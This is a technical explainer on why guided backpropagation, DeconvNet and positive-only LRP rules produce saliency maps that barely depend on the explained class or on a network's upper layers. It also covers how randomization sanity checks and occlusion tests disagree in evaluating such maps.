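$$S_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{ijk}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

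Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter, and the top weight $V_{ijk}$ determines how much that filter's response to patch $j$ counts towards class $k$. Every weight in both layers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

Now run guided backpropagation from logit $k$. The signal that reaches the ReLU for filter $i$ and patch $j$ is simply the top weight $V_{ijk}$. The backward ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The mask sets it to zero if the filter didn't fire on that patch, meaning that $w_i \cdot y_j$ was not positive. Whatever is left multiplies the filter's own weights, so patch $j$ receives

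$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ijk}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0] \cdot w_i$$

The full map puts each $m_j$ back where its patch came from and adds the values wherever patches overlap.

With many filters, a sum like this is close to $N$ times the average of its terms. The top weights are independent of the filters, so the average of the product is the product of the two averages, which we can calculate separately.

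If the top weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, replacing the negative weights with zeros makes their average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. This average is the same for every class. The class appears in the formula only through the top weights, so the map no longer depends on which class it was supposed to explain.

The filters take a little geometry. Patch $y_j$ divides all possible filters into two halves. Those that point roughly the same way as the patch fire, and those that point away from it don't. Among the filters that fire, every sideways direction is as common as its opposite, so the sideways parts cancel. The parts along the patch are all positive, so they add up. Counting the filters that didn't fire as zero, the average is

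$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

where $\lVert y_j \rVert$ is the patch's norm, its length as a vector.

For example, let the patch have two pixels, $y = (1, 0)$, and let $c = 1$. A filter $w = (w_1, w_2)$ fires when $w_1$ is positive. Among the filters that fire, the first weight averages about 0.8, and the second averages 0 because it is negative as often as positive. Only half the filters fire and the rest contribute nothing, so the overall average is about (0.4, 0), a fainter copy of the patch. For the patch (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation gives about (0.24, 0.32). The filters are untrained, but only those that fire on the patch are counted, and on average those filters resemble it.

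Putting the two averages together gives

$$m_j \approx N \cdot \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

Guided backpropagation returns each patch to its original position. If the filters move one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border lies in the same number of patches, so the overlapping copies add up to the image. Nie and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any logit $k$, suitably rescaled, is approximately the input $x$.

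In the last step, the average recovers only the direction of a patch, because the formula divides by the patch's norm. A bright patch and a dim patch with the same pattern therefore come out equally strong. In their Appendix B, Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all patches have the same norm, so the division only rescales the whole picture. Photographs rarely satisfy this assumption.

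If a row of four pixels is (0, 3, 4, 0) and the filters are two pixels wide, the patches are (0, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0). Divided by their norms, they become (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Added together at their original positions, these give (0, 1.6, 1.8, 0). The bright pixels are in the right places, but their ratio has changed from 3:4 to 8:9. The calculation therefore predicts that a real photograph will be redrawn with its brightness evened out, regardless of the class.

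### Why small filters matter

An average over finitely many filters is never exact. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping its error below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters. A 3 by 3 pixel filter on a colour image has $p = 27$ weights, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ would take about 2,700 filters. The estimate is an upper bound and leaves out some constant factors, so it is only a rough guide.

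Each unit in a fully connected layer takes in the whole image rather than a patch. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $p$ is then 150,528, and by the same formula the layer would need about 15 million units. Hardly any layer is that wide, so a fully connected network with random weights should give noise, even with guided backpropagation.

Nie and colleagues checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and its guided backpropagation map clearly showed the cat. The map from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units showed only noise. They then varied the width of both networks, shrinking the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected one to save computation. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network produced a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

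The estimate $p/\epsilon^2$ can't explain that last comparison by itself. The fully connected network had almost six units for every input value, while the convolutional network had fewer than half as many filters as weights per filter, so by that estimate the fully connected network should have redrawn the input better. The convolutional network probably did better because its patches overlapped. Its filters moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel lay in about 12 patches, and adding up 12 noisy copies removes some of the noise.

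### Why the gradient and DeconvNet give noise

Removing the backward ReLU leaves the plain gradient. The top weights now keep their signs, and they are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero. The patch therefore no longer builds up in the sum, and only random scatter remains. With 10,000 filters and $c = 1$, the guided sum reaches about 1,600 in the direction of the patch. The gradient's sum in that direction is typically about 70 in size and is as likely to point away from the patch as towards it. In Theorem 2, Nie and colleagues describe the resulting map as pure Gaussian noise, which accurately represents a network with random weights.

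DeconvNet produces noise in this network for a different reason. It does discard the negative top weights, but without the mask it includes every filter, whether or not the filter fired. The average of all random filters is zero, so the result in the two-pixel example is (0, 0) instead of (0.4, 0).

With max-pooling, DeconvNet starts to redraw the image too. The switches send the signal back only to the position that had the largest response in its window, which is usually positive, so the signal mostly reaches positions that the missing mask would have let through. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet's output changed from noise to a recognizable cat, while the maps from the other two methods stayed much the same.

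The switches are an imperfect substitute, though, because they send the signal back to only one position in a window of four, even if the filter fired at all four. Adding more filters doesn't fix this, which may be why DeconvNet's pictures have a strange texture that guided backpropagation's don't.

Springenberg and colleagues saw the same effect in 2014, when they introduced guided backpropagation. Their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches, and DeconvNet failed completely on it, while guided backpropagation worked well. They considered this an advantage of their method, but the analysis by Nie and colleagues suggests that it worked because the mask already contains enough information about the image to redraw it.

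In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to measure how much information the masks and switches hold. They trained a second network to reconstruct a photograph from the first network's output, with or without this information. Using both gave a reconstruction error 15% lower than using the switches alone and 46% lower than using the masks alone. A method that takes this information from the forward pass can therefore produce a detailed picture even if the signal it passes back contributes little information.

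### What changes after training

Real classifiers have many layers and trained weights, but the depth matters little. Nie and colleagues show that in a deep random network, the signals arriving at the first convolutional layer are still approximately independent normal numbers with mean zero, so the same calculation applies. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine details of the cat photograph.

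Training matters more, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, for example, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and come out blank in the map. Nie et al. call the set of such patches a dead zone. Higher convolutional layers remove more patches. The map from a trained network therefore shows only part of the image, with much of the background missing. Like Adebayo et al., Nie et al. found the map very similar to the output of an edge detector, except that guided backpropagation left out some of the background.

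A clean background adds to the risk of confirmation bias, since the filtering could be the same whichever class the map explains.

Nie and colleagues give a separate argument that it is. They plotted the weights leading into two randomly picked units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, and the two histograms were nearly identical. From this they infer that, under guided backpropagation, every unit in the layer sends back almost the same picture, $F(x)$, which is the image as filtered by the convolutional layers. Let $a_{mk}$ be the signal from class $k$ that reaches unit $m$, after the backward ReLU has removed any negative values. The map is then

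$$s_k(x) \approx \frac{\sum_m a_{mk}\, F(x)}{\sum_m a_{mk}} = F(x)$$

An average of identical pictures is the same picture, however much each one counts.

This argument is much weaker than the theorem. Two units are a small sample, and two lists of weights can have the same histogram while their largest values fall on completely different features. Finding out whether a trained network's map depends on the class requires experiments.

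In one such experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up to a certain layer and left everything above it random. As they extended the trained part through the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained part reached the first convolution of the fifth and last block, the map looked almost the same as the one from the fully trained network, although the three fully connected layers, which turn features into a decision, were still random.

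They also did the reverse, randomizing one layer and keeping the rest trained. Randomizing the first layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block gave a clean map that still showed much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth block gave a clean map with no background. The early layers therefore affect the map most.

This agrees with the corrected 2018 weight randomization results, in which guided backpropagation's maps depend on the lower layers but not the higher ones. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical even when the lower layers were randomized.

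Nie and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in ResNet-50, apart from a grid-like texture in the maps. They suspect the texture comes from the network's skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged, but they didn't test this.

A map that ignores the class can still help find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the guided backpropagation rule, under the name DeSaliNet, to the trained classifier AlexNet and used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs. The average overlap with the hand-marked object was 56%, compared with 46% for a fixed blob used in place of the map. AlexNet had been trained to recognize fewer than half of the object categories, so its filters do pick out objects in general, and the map reflects that. But the plain gradient did slightly better, at 57%, despite its much fuzzier maps.

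### Swapping the class

The most direct test of class sensitivity is to compute the map for a different class while keeping the image and network the same. This requires only one more backward pass, with no retraining or random weights. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a map that explains the "cat" logit should differ from one that explains the "dog" logit.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran an early version of this test in 2016. They kept the masks and switches from the forward pass but started the backward pass from a different neuron, or from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely changed, especially when the backward pass started from a deep layer.

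They compare this to the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves. If we keep the positions of the waves and replace their strengths with random numbers, the edges in the picture are still recognizable. Similarly, the masks and switches record where the filters fired but not how strongly, and that is enough to draw the outlines.

Nie and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale, using a VGG-16 with random weights and a trained one. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each class, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.

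Mahendran and Vedaldi found that plain gradient maps also changed very little, while Nie and colleagues found that they changed a lot. The choice of measurement may explain the disagreement. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, and gradient maps tend to be brightest around the main object whichever class they explain. A pixel-by-pixel distance also picks up changes in the fine speckle, which a person would probably ignore.

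A large distance also doesn't prove that a map is right. In the random network, the gradient maps are pure noise, and two samples of noise are far apart too. This test shows only that the plain gradient's maps depend on the class, although Nie and colleagues conclude that they highlight the pixels that matter for the class. The two studies agree about guided backpropagation.

Other measurements support this. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one on 200 images, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that ignore the later layers, including guided backpropagation, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

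Selvaraju and colleagues instead showed people maps and asked which class each one explained. People answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with DeconvNet. Combining either method with Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61%, so the extra information about the class came from Grad-CAM. They remark that guided backpropagation looks nicer than DeconvNet but separates the classes less well. In the network Nie and colleagues trained, swapping the class also changed DeconvNet's maps slightly more than guided backpropagation's.

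Another way to change the class is to change the network's decision. Nie and colleagues changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda slightly, in the direction that increased the network's error. The picture still looks like a panda to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably. The maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same, even though they were now supposed to explain a different answer.

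We would expect that from a method that redraws its input, since the input had hardly changed. The example is less convincing as evidence for the plain gradient, because gradient maps are noisy and a random disturbance of the same size might have changed this one too, without changing the answer. Comparing the original disturbance with a random one would settle this.

Researchers still use guided backpropagation to explain decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, among other works, advises against relying on it alone for claims about how a particular model reasons. Yet *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a study of a heart condition, describes its maps as measuring how relevant each part of a heart recording is to the network's score. The theorem is not specific to photographs, since Nie and colleagues write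 it for a one-dimensional row of values, which is also the form of a single heart trace. Before reading such a map as an explanation of a diagnosis, a researcher could recompute it for a different diagnosis of the same recording and see whether it changes.

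## Why positive-only relevance rules ignore the last layers

Guided backpropagation produces maps that barely depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in methods that divide the class score among the neurons and pass the shares down to the pixels, but the cause is different. The most popular rule for dividing the score passes on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices gives nearly the same picture whatever signal enters at the top.

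### Passing on only the positive contributions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a fixed amount of "relevance" and distributes it layer by layer, from the output down to the pixels. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. If lower neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$ and its weight to neuron $j$ is $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = h_i w_{ij}$. The basic rule is

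$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this gives the same map as gradient times input, which tends to be noisy. The z+ rule gives cleaner maps by leaving out every negative contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 3 receives contributions of 2, 4 and −3 from the three neurons below it. The basic rule passes back 2, 4 and −3. The z+ rule divides the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions, which total 6, and passes back 1, 2 and 0. Both sets add up to 3, but the z+ rule drops the third neuron's negative contribution.

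The z+ rule is also called α1β0 in LRP, because it is the α = 1, β = 0 case of a more general rule. That rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, then subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that using z+ in every layer amounts to another method, Excitation Backprop. Deep Taylor Decomposition, from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), aims to keep relevance non-negative at every layer and uses the z+ rule wherever a layer follows a ReLU. More recently, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares z+ with three other LRP rules.

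### Why the class drops out of the product

Let $Z_l$ be the matrix of shares for layer $l$, so that entry $(i, j)$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. The whole map is then

$$\text{map} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where $v$ contains the logit at the position of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. Choosing another class changes only $v$, at the far right of the product.

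Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices $A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots$ converges to a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The proof assumes that the matrices have a maximum size and approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

The proof can be pictured geometrically, with each column of the first matrix as an arrow. Because the matrix has no negative entries, all the arrows lie in the positive quadrant and form a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces them with weighted sums of the old arrows. None of the weights is negative, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Under the right conditions, the cone keeps narrowing until only one direction is left.

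This happens quickly even in a small example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine of the angle between the two columns is 0.80 for $A$, 0.976 for $A^2$ and 0.997 for $A^3$. If the columns stand for two classes, their maps after three layers are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which look almost identical.

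A negative entry can prevent this. Changing the lower-left 1 to −1 puts the columns at right angles, and they stay at right angles however often the matrix is multiplied by itself. But negative entries don't always prevent it. If both 1s become −1, repeated multiplication leaves the columns pointing in almost opposite directions, so the two maps differ in little more than their sign.

The theorem's conditions are slightly too weak. With

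$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

the columns are neither zero nor at right angles, yet the cosine rises from 0.45 and stalls at 0.71. Sixt and colleagues exclude this case, where a column has a single nonzero entry, at the end of their proof but not in the theorem itself. Larger matrices can stall without such a column, if relevance that starts in one group of neurons can never leave it. A limit with only positive entries avoids the problem.

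Now suppose the product for the lower layers has converged to the rank-1 matrix $c\,\gamma^T$, a column $c$ times a row $\gamma^T$. For any vector $u$ that arrives from the layers above,

$$(c\,\gamma^T)\,u = (\gamma^T u)\,c$$

The factor $\gamma^T u$ is a single number, so the last layer can only change the strength or sign of the picture $c$. Under the z+ rule, each neuron's shares add up to 1, so if we leave out biases, the map is a fixed picture multiplied by the logit. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes differences in strength, but a negative logit still inverts the map. Sixt and colleagues saw such inversions when they randomized the last layer, so they also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity.

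*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) describes relevance as the chance of picking a neuron when we start at the output and repeatedly draw a "winner" from the layer below. This is a random walk down the network, and after enough well-mixed steps, its position depends little on where it began.

### Measuring the loss layer by layer

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues first simulated convergence with random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative and half their entries were zero, their product converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

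Convolutional layers mix relevance less thoroughly than fully connected ones. A 1 by 1 filter never moves relevance between positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters spread relevance slowly, but the last feature maps in ResNet-50 are only 7 by 7, so a few such layers are enough to reach most of the grid.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both down using the method's rule, and computed the cosine between the results at each layer below. A cosine near 1 means the lower layers produce the same pattern whatever relevance they receive from above. For convolutional layers, they computed the cosine at each position separately, so a high value there shows local convergence, but the relevance map for the whole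 image may still vary.

They ran this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 images and five random vectors per image.

| Method | How it treats negative relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | keeps it | no convergence |
| z+ rule (α1β0) | drops it | among the fastest to converge |
| LRP α2β1 | gives it less weight | converges |
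| LRP α5β4 | gives it nearly equal weight | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | keeps it | converges, but more slowly |
| DeepLIFT | mixes it with positive relevance | no convergence |
| DeepLIFT, ablated | keeps it separate | among the fastest to converge |

The fault appeared even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the median cosine for the z+ rule was within one millionth of 1. LRP α5β4 partly avoided the fault on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

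PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by an estimate of the direction of the useful signal in the data. Its matrices can have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the evidence that it converges is experimental.

The random-logit test, which compares a method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, separated the methods in the same way. In one example on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. After rescaling, the L1 norm of the difference between the two maps (the sum of the absolute differences) was only 0.00037. The weight randomization test gave the same grouping, and the failing methods' maps stayed similar even when some convolutional layers had random weights.

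### Why DeepLIFT passes

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's activations on an input with those on a reference, such as a black or blurred image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed the other. For neurons whose activation is higher than on the reference, the positive part is

$$r^+_{l} = (W^+)^T r^+_{l+1} + (W^-)^T r^-_{l+1}$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the layer's positive and negative weights. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive.

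Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange in an ablated version, leaving only positive weights for positive relevance and negative weights for negative relevance. The positive chain then consists of non-negative matrices. So does the negative chain if we multiply its matrices in pairs, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The theorem therefore predicts that both chains converge, and on VGG-16 the ablated version did. On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the first layers. To avoid convergence, a rule must let negative relevance mix with positive relevance as well as keep it.

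A newer experiment fits this explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* splits a trained network into two parts that have only non-negative weights and whose difference equals the original output. This leaves the basic LRP rule with almost no negative contributions to pass on. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the rule's maps kept a rank correlation of at least 0.999 with the originals, compared with 0.27 for DeepLIFT and 0.08 for gradient times input. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients, but the same result would also follow from the rank-1 theorem.

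### Partial repairs and a counterexample

One common fix is to use different rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such combinations give more faithful maps than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional ones. The maps did change with the last layers, but only coarsely. For example, if a network's last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells, the upper layers can brighten or darken each of the 64 areas but cannot change the detail inside them (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*). Combining rules didn't help on ResNet-50, because the network averages each feature map over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass sends the same signal to every position.

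Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Because the two maps are nearly identical, only a faint difference remains, and the subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence.

The strongest evidence for the z+ rule comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. That study tested attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, where the objects that matter to each question are known. LRP scored best when it used the z+ rule in every hidden layer, and it generally beat the other methods.

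Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind and compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer, a wrong answer and a different question. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but the map looked the same when they changed the answer, even when it was supposed to show evidence for the wrong object. This happens because the network adds the encoded question to the image features well before the final layers, so the map can highlight the right object without depending on how the network reaches its answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the map would not change if a developer fine-tuned only the last layers for a new task.

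### One explanation for both kinds of method

Guided backpropagation and LRP produce maps that look much alike, but neither theorem covers both methods. The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative weights, and the theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't apply to LRP. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) trace both kinds of map to a single property, which they call a negative filtering rule.

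Take the ordinary backward pass, in which a signal $r$ goes through a layer's ReLU mask $M$ and weights $W$. A filter $F$ sets some of the terms to zero. It counts as a negative filter if, whenever it removes anything, the result agrees better with the activations $A$ of the layer below:

$$\langle A,\, F(WM)\,r \rangle > \langle A,\, WM\,r \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. For guided backpropagation, the dot product on the right is the sum of each active neuron's activation times its backward signal. If two neurons have activations 2 and 3 and signals 4 and −1, the sum is 8 − 3 = 5. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal, which raises the sum to 8.

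The z+ rule drops negative weights instead, with the same effect. To fit the rule into the definition, Zheng and colleagues omit its normalizing factor, arguing that maps are rescaled anyway. This is only an approximation, because the factor differs between neurons and a single rescaling of the map can't undo it.

They then prove two theorems about alignment, the cosine between a map and the input. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. This result extends Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues from normally distributed weights to any isotropic distribution, one in which all directions are equally likely.

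The other theorem explains why the effect survives in deep networks. If a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a backward signal that matches the layer's activations gives a better-aligned map than a random signal. Alignment in one layer therefore improves alignment in the next. Randomizing the upper layers doesn't prevent this, because random weights also produce alignment. The conditions held approximately in a random VGG-16 but less well in the trained one, whose maps were also less aligned with the input.

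Zheng and colleagues tested their account against three older ones:

- **Nie and colleagues.** Weights drawn from a ring, which are isotropic but not normally distributed, gave about the same alignment as normal ones. Drawing each weight uniformly from −1 to 1 gave much worse alignment. This extends the older theorem rather than refuting it, since Nie and colleagues assumed normal weights without proving that others fail.
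- **Sixt and colleagues.** If upper layers never matter, deleting their weights should have no more effect than randomizing them. But when Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer and one row and column of each convolutional filter, much of the picture disappeared. This is a weaker objection than it seems. So many zeros can violate the conditions of the rank-1 theorem, and where convergence is only local, positions that receive no relevance stay blank.
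- ***Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.** That paper attributes the insensitivity to large activations that survive randomization. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10% of the nonzero activations. The maps differed when they started near the input but became the same when they started higher up, so large activations aren't necessary. For the z+ rule, the rank-1 theorem predicts this as well.

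The new account covers more methods, but the rank-1 theorem is more precise about the last layer. Better alignment with the input doesn't by itself imply that two classes get the same map.

### What the maps still show

Zheng and colleagues think these maps still show which input information the model uses, though not how important each pixel is. For example, when the background is missing from a trained network's maps, they take this to mean that the background information fails to activate the higher layers.

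They also fed guided backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images, and measured how much the evidence for its decision changed. When the map produced nearly the same evidence as the original image, the classifier's original answer was more likely to be correct. However, this procedure runs the whole classifier again, including its last layers, so the extra information about the decision comes from that second run, not from the map.

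It is therefore safer to read such a map as showing what information reaches the upper layers, whether or not the decision uses it. That can help locate where a network discards the background, but it is a poor basis for a training signal. Suppose two classifiers have the same early layers, which detect both birds and branches, but the last layer of one relies on the bird and the last layer of the other relies on the branch. If the z+ rule has fully converged and the maps are rescaled, a penalty on the branch's pixels is the same for both, so it does not favor the classifier that uses the bird. As with guided backpropagation, training could still lower the penalty by changing the early layers. Without rescaling, it could also lower the penalty by shrinking the logit, which makes the whole map fainter but does not change how much the classifier relies on the branch.

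## What the randomization tests miss

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly when researchers randomize a network's top layers, but they do well on occlusion tests, another common check. In an occlusion test, a researcher covers the parts of an image that the method scores highest and measures how far the model's output falls. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of test on the same classifiers and found that the methods that did worse on one did better on the other. This means that either the randomization tests reject some good tools or the occlusion test accepts some bad ones.

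### Covering what the map marks

An occlusion test changes the image and keeps the trained model fixed. Suppose a class score of 9 comes from three regions that contribute 5, 3 and 1. Covering them in that order leaves a score of 4, then 1, then 0. If a map ranks them in reverse, covering them in the map's order leaves 8, then 5, then 0. A faster drop in the score indicates a better ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the reverse test, in which the researcher starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring parts first and watches how quickly the prediction recovers.

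Binder and colleagues used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In each image, they found the 30 regions with the highest average attribution, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaced them one at a time with the same regions from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less strange than one with random patches. As they replaced the regions, the softmax score fell substantially faster with guided backpropagation and several LRP rules than with the input gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

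A similar conflict appears in *qZACH-ViT*. Two of the methods it tested produced nearly the same maps before and after full randomization (cosine similarity close to 1), but did well when the researchers perturbed the input. The researchers treat those good scores with caution.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has faults too. A half-blurred photograph is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and covering the regions in a different way can change the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that tests in this family also differ in which inputs they compare, how they assess the model's response and how they combine the results.

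Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation. Blurring hardly changes a patch of clear sky but destroys the detail in a bird's feathers, so a map that marks fine detail has an advantage even if it doesn't depend on the model. Guided backpropagation's maps resemble those of an edge detector. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would have shown how large this advantage is.

The two results are compatible. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that marks that object will usually mark something the classifier needs, even if the map doesn't respond to the layers that make the decision. Occlusion measures how well a map fits one trained model, but a training signal also has to change when that model's weights change.

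### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the similarity measures reward noise. In each window, the structural similarity index (SSIM) multiplies a factor that compares the means of two maps, $A$ and $B$, by a factor that depends on their covariance. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero on average. The factor for the means is never more than 1, so the expected score is at most

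$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps and $c_2$ is one of the small constants in the SSIM formula. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and a covariance that isn't negative, no pair of maps gets a lower expected score than an uncorrelated pair. For two maps of uniform noise between 0 and 1, each variance is about 0.083. With $c_2 = 0.0009$, a common choice for that range, the score is about 0.005. Since the weight randomization test counts low similarity as good, a tool that returns random numbers gets a nearly perfect result. The baseline of Adebayo and colleagues, in which maps of pure noise scored close to zero on every measure, already contained this problem.

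Changing the measure doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues prove the same for Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. If each map is rescaled so that its average squared score is 1, two unrelated maps with means near zero have a mean squared difference of about 1 + 1 = 2. In their experiments, the input gradient and integrated gradients both came close to 2.

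This matters because gradient maps are noisy. In a deep ReLU network, a small change in the input switches some ReLUs on and others off, and the gradient jumps each time. Suppose a map consists of a fixed picture, which is the same for every model, plus noise that changes with the weights and has nine times the picture's variance. Maps from two unrelated networks then have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The tool passes, even though the only part a person could recognize doesn't depend on the model. Binder and colleagues also warn that tuning an attribution method to do well on this test may lead to choosing a noisier one.

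Some researchers still conclude more from a pass than it supports. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, treats a changed map as a sign that the explanation is tied to the model's internal mechanisms. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tests a method in which a second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and produces the map. The maps' similarity after randomization was only 0.051, and the paper concludes that the method hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the object. But randomizing the classifier scrambles the second network's input, so its map would very likely change even if it had learned only to outline objects.

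### Why a faithful map can stay similar

The other reason concerns the randomization itself. The network has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta)$, where $\phi$ is the part below the randomized layers and $\theta$ holds the random weights. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing computed from $\phi$ can, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16, up to layer 12, and randomized the remaining weights five times. In a photograph of a person holding a fish, the LRP maps still left the lake unmarked and marked the outline of the fish.

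Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron in a randomized layer receives two groups of positive activations, and every activation in group $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in group $S$. The weights are random with mean zero. When the larger activations make a positive contribution in total, the chance that the smaller ones contribute even more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

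where $|L|$ and $|S|$ are the sizes of the groups. With equal groups and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. If the smaller activations are 25 times as numerous, it rises to 25%. A region that strongly activates the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output of a randomized network too. The proof covers a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on what they saw in the maps.

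Skip connections preserve even more. When they randomized one convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal had bypassed the random layer. They describe such a network approximately as

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where $B$ is the part that goes around the randomized weights. In the LRP maps, the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed, while the part that came through the random weights changed a lot. Since the output had changed little, a faithful map should also have changed little.

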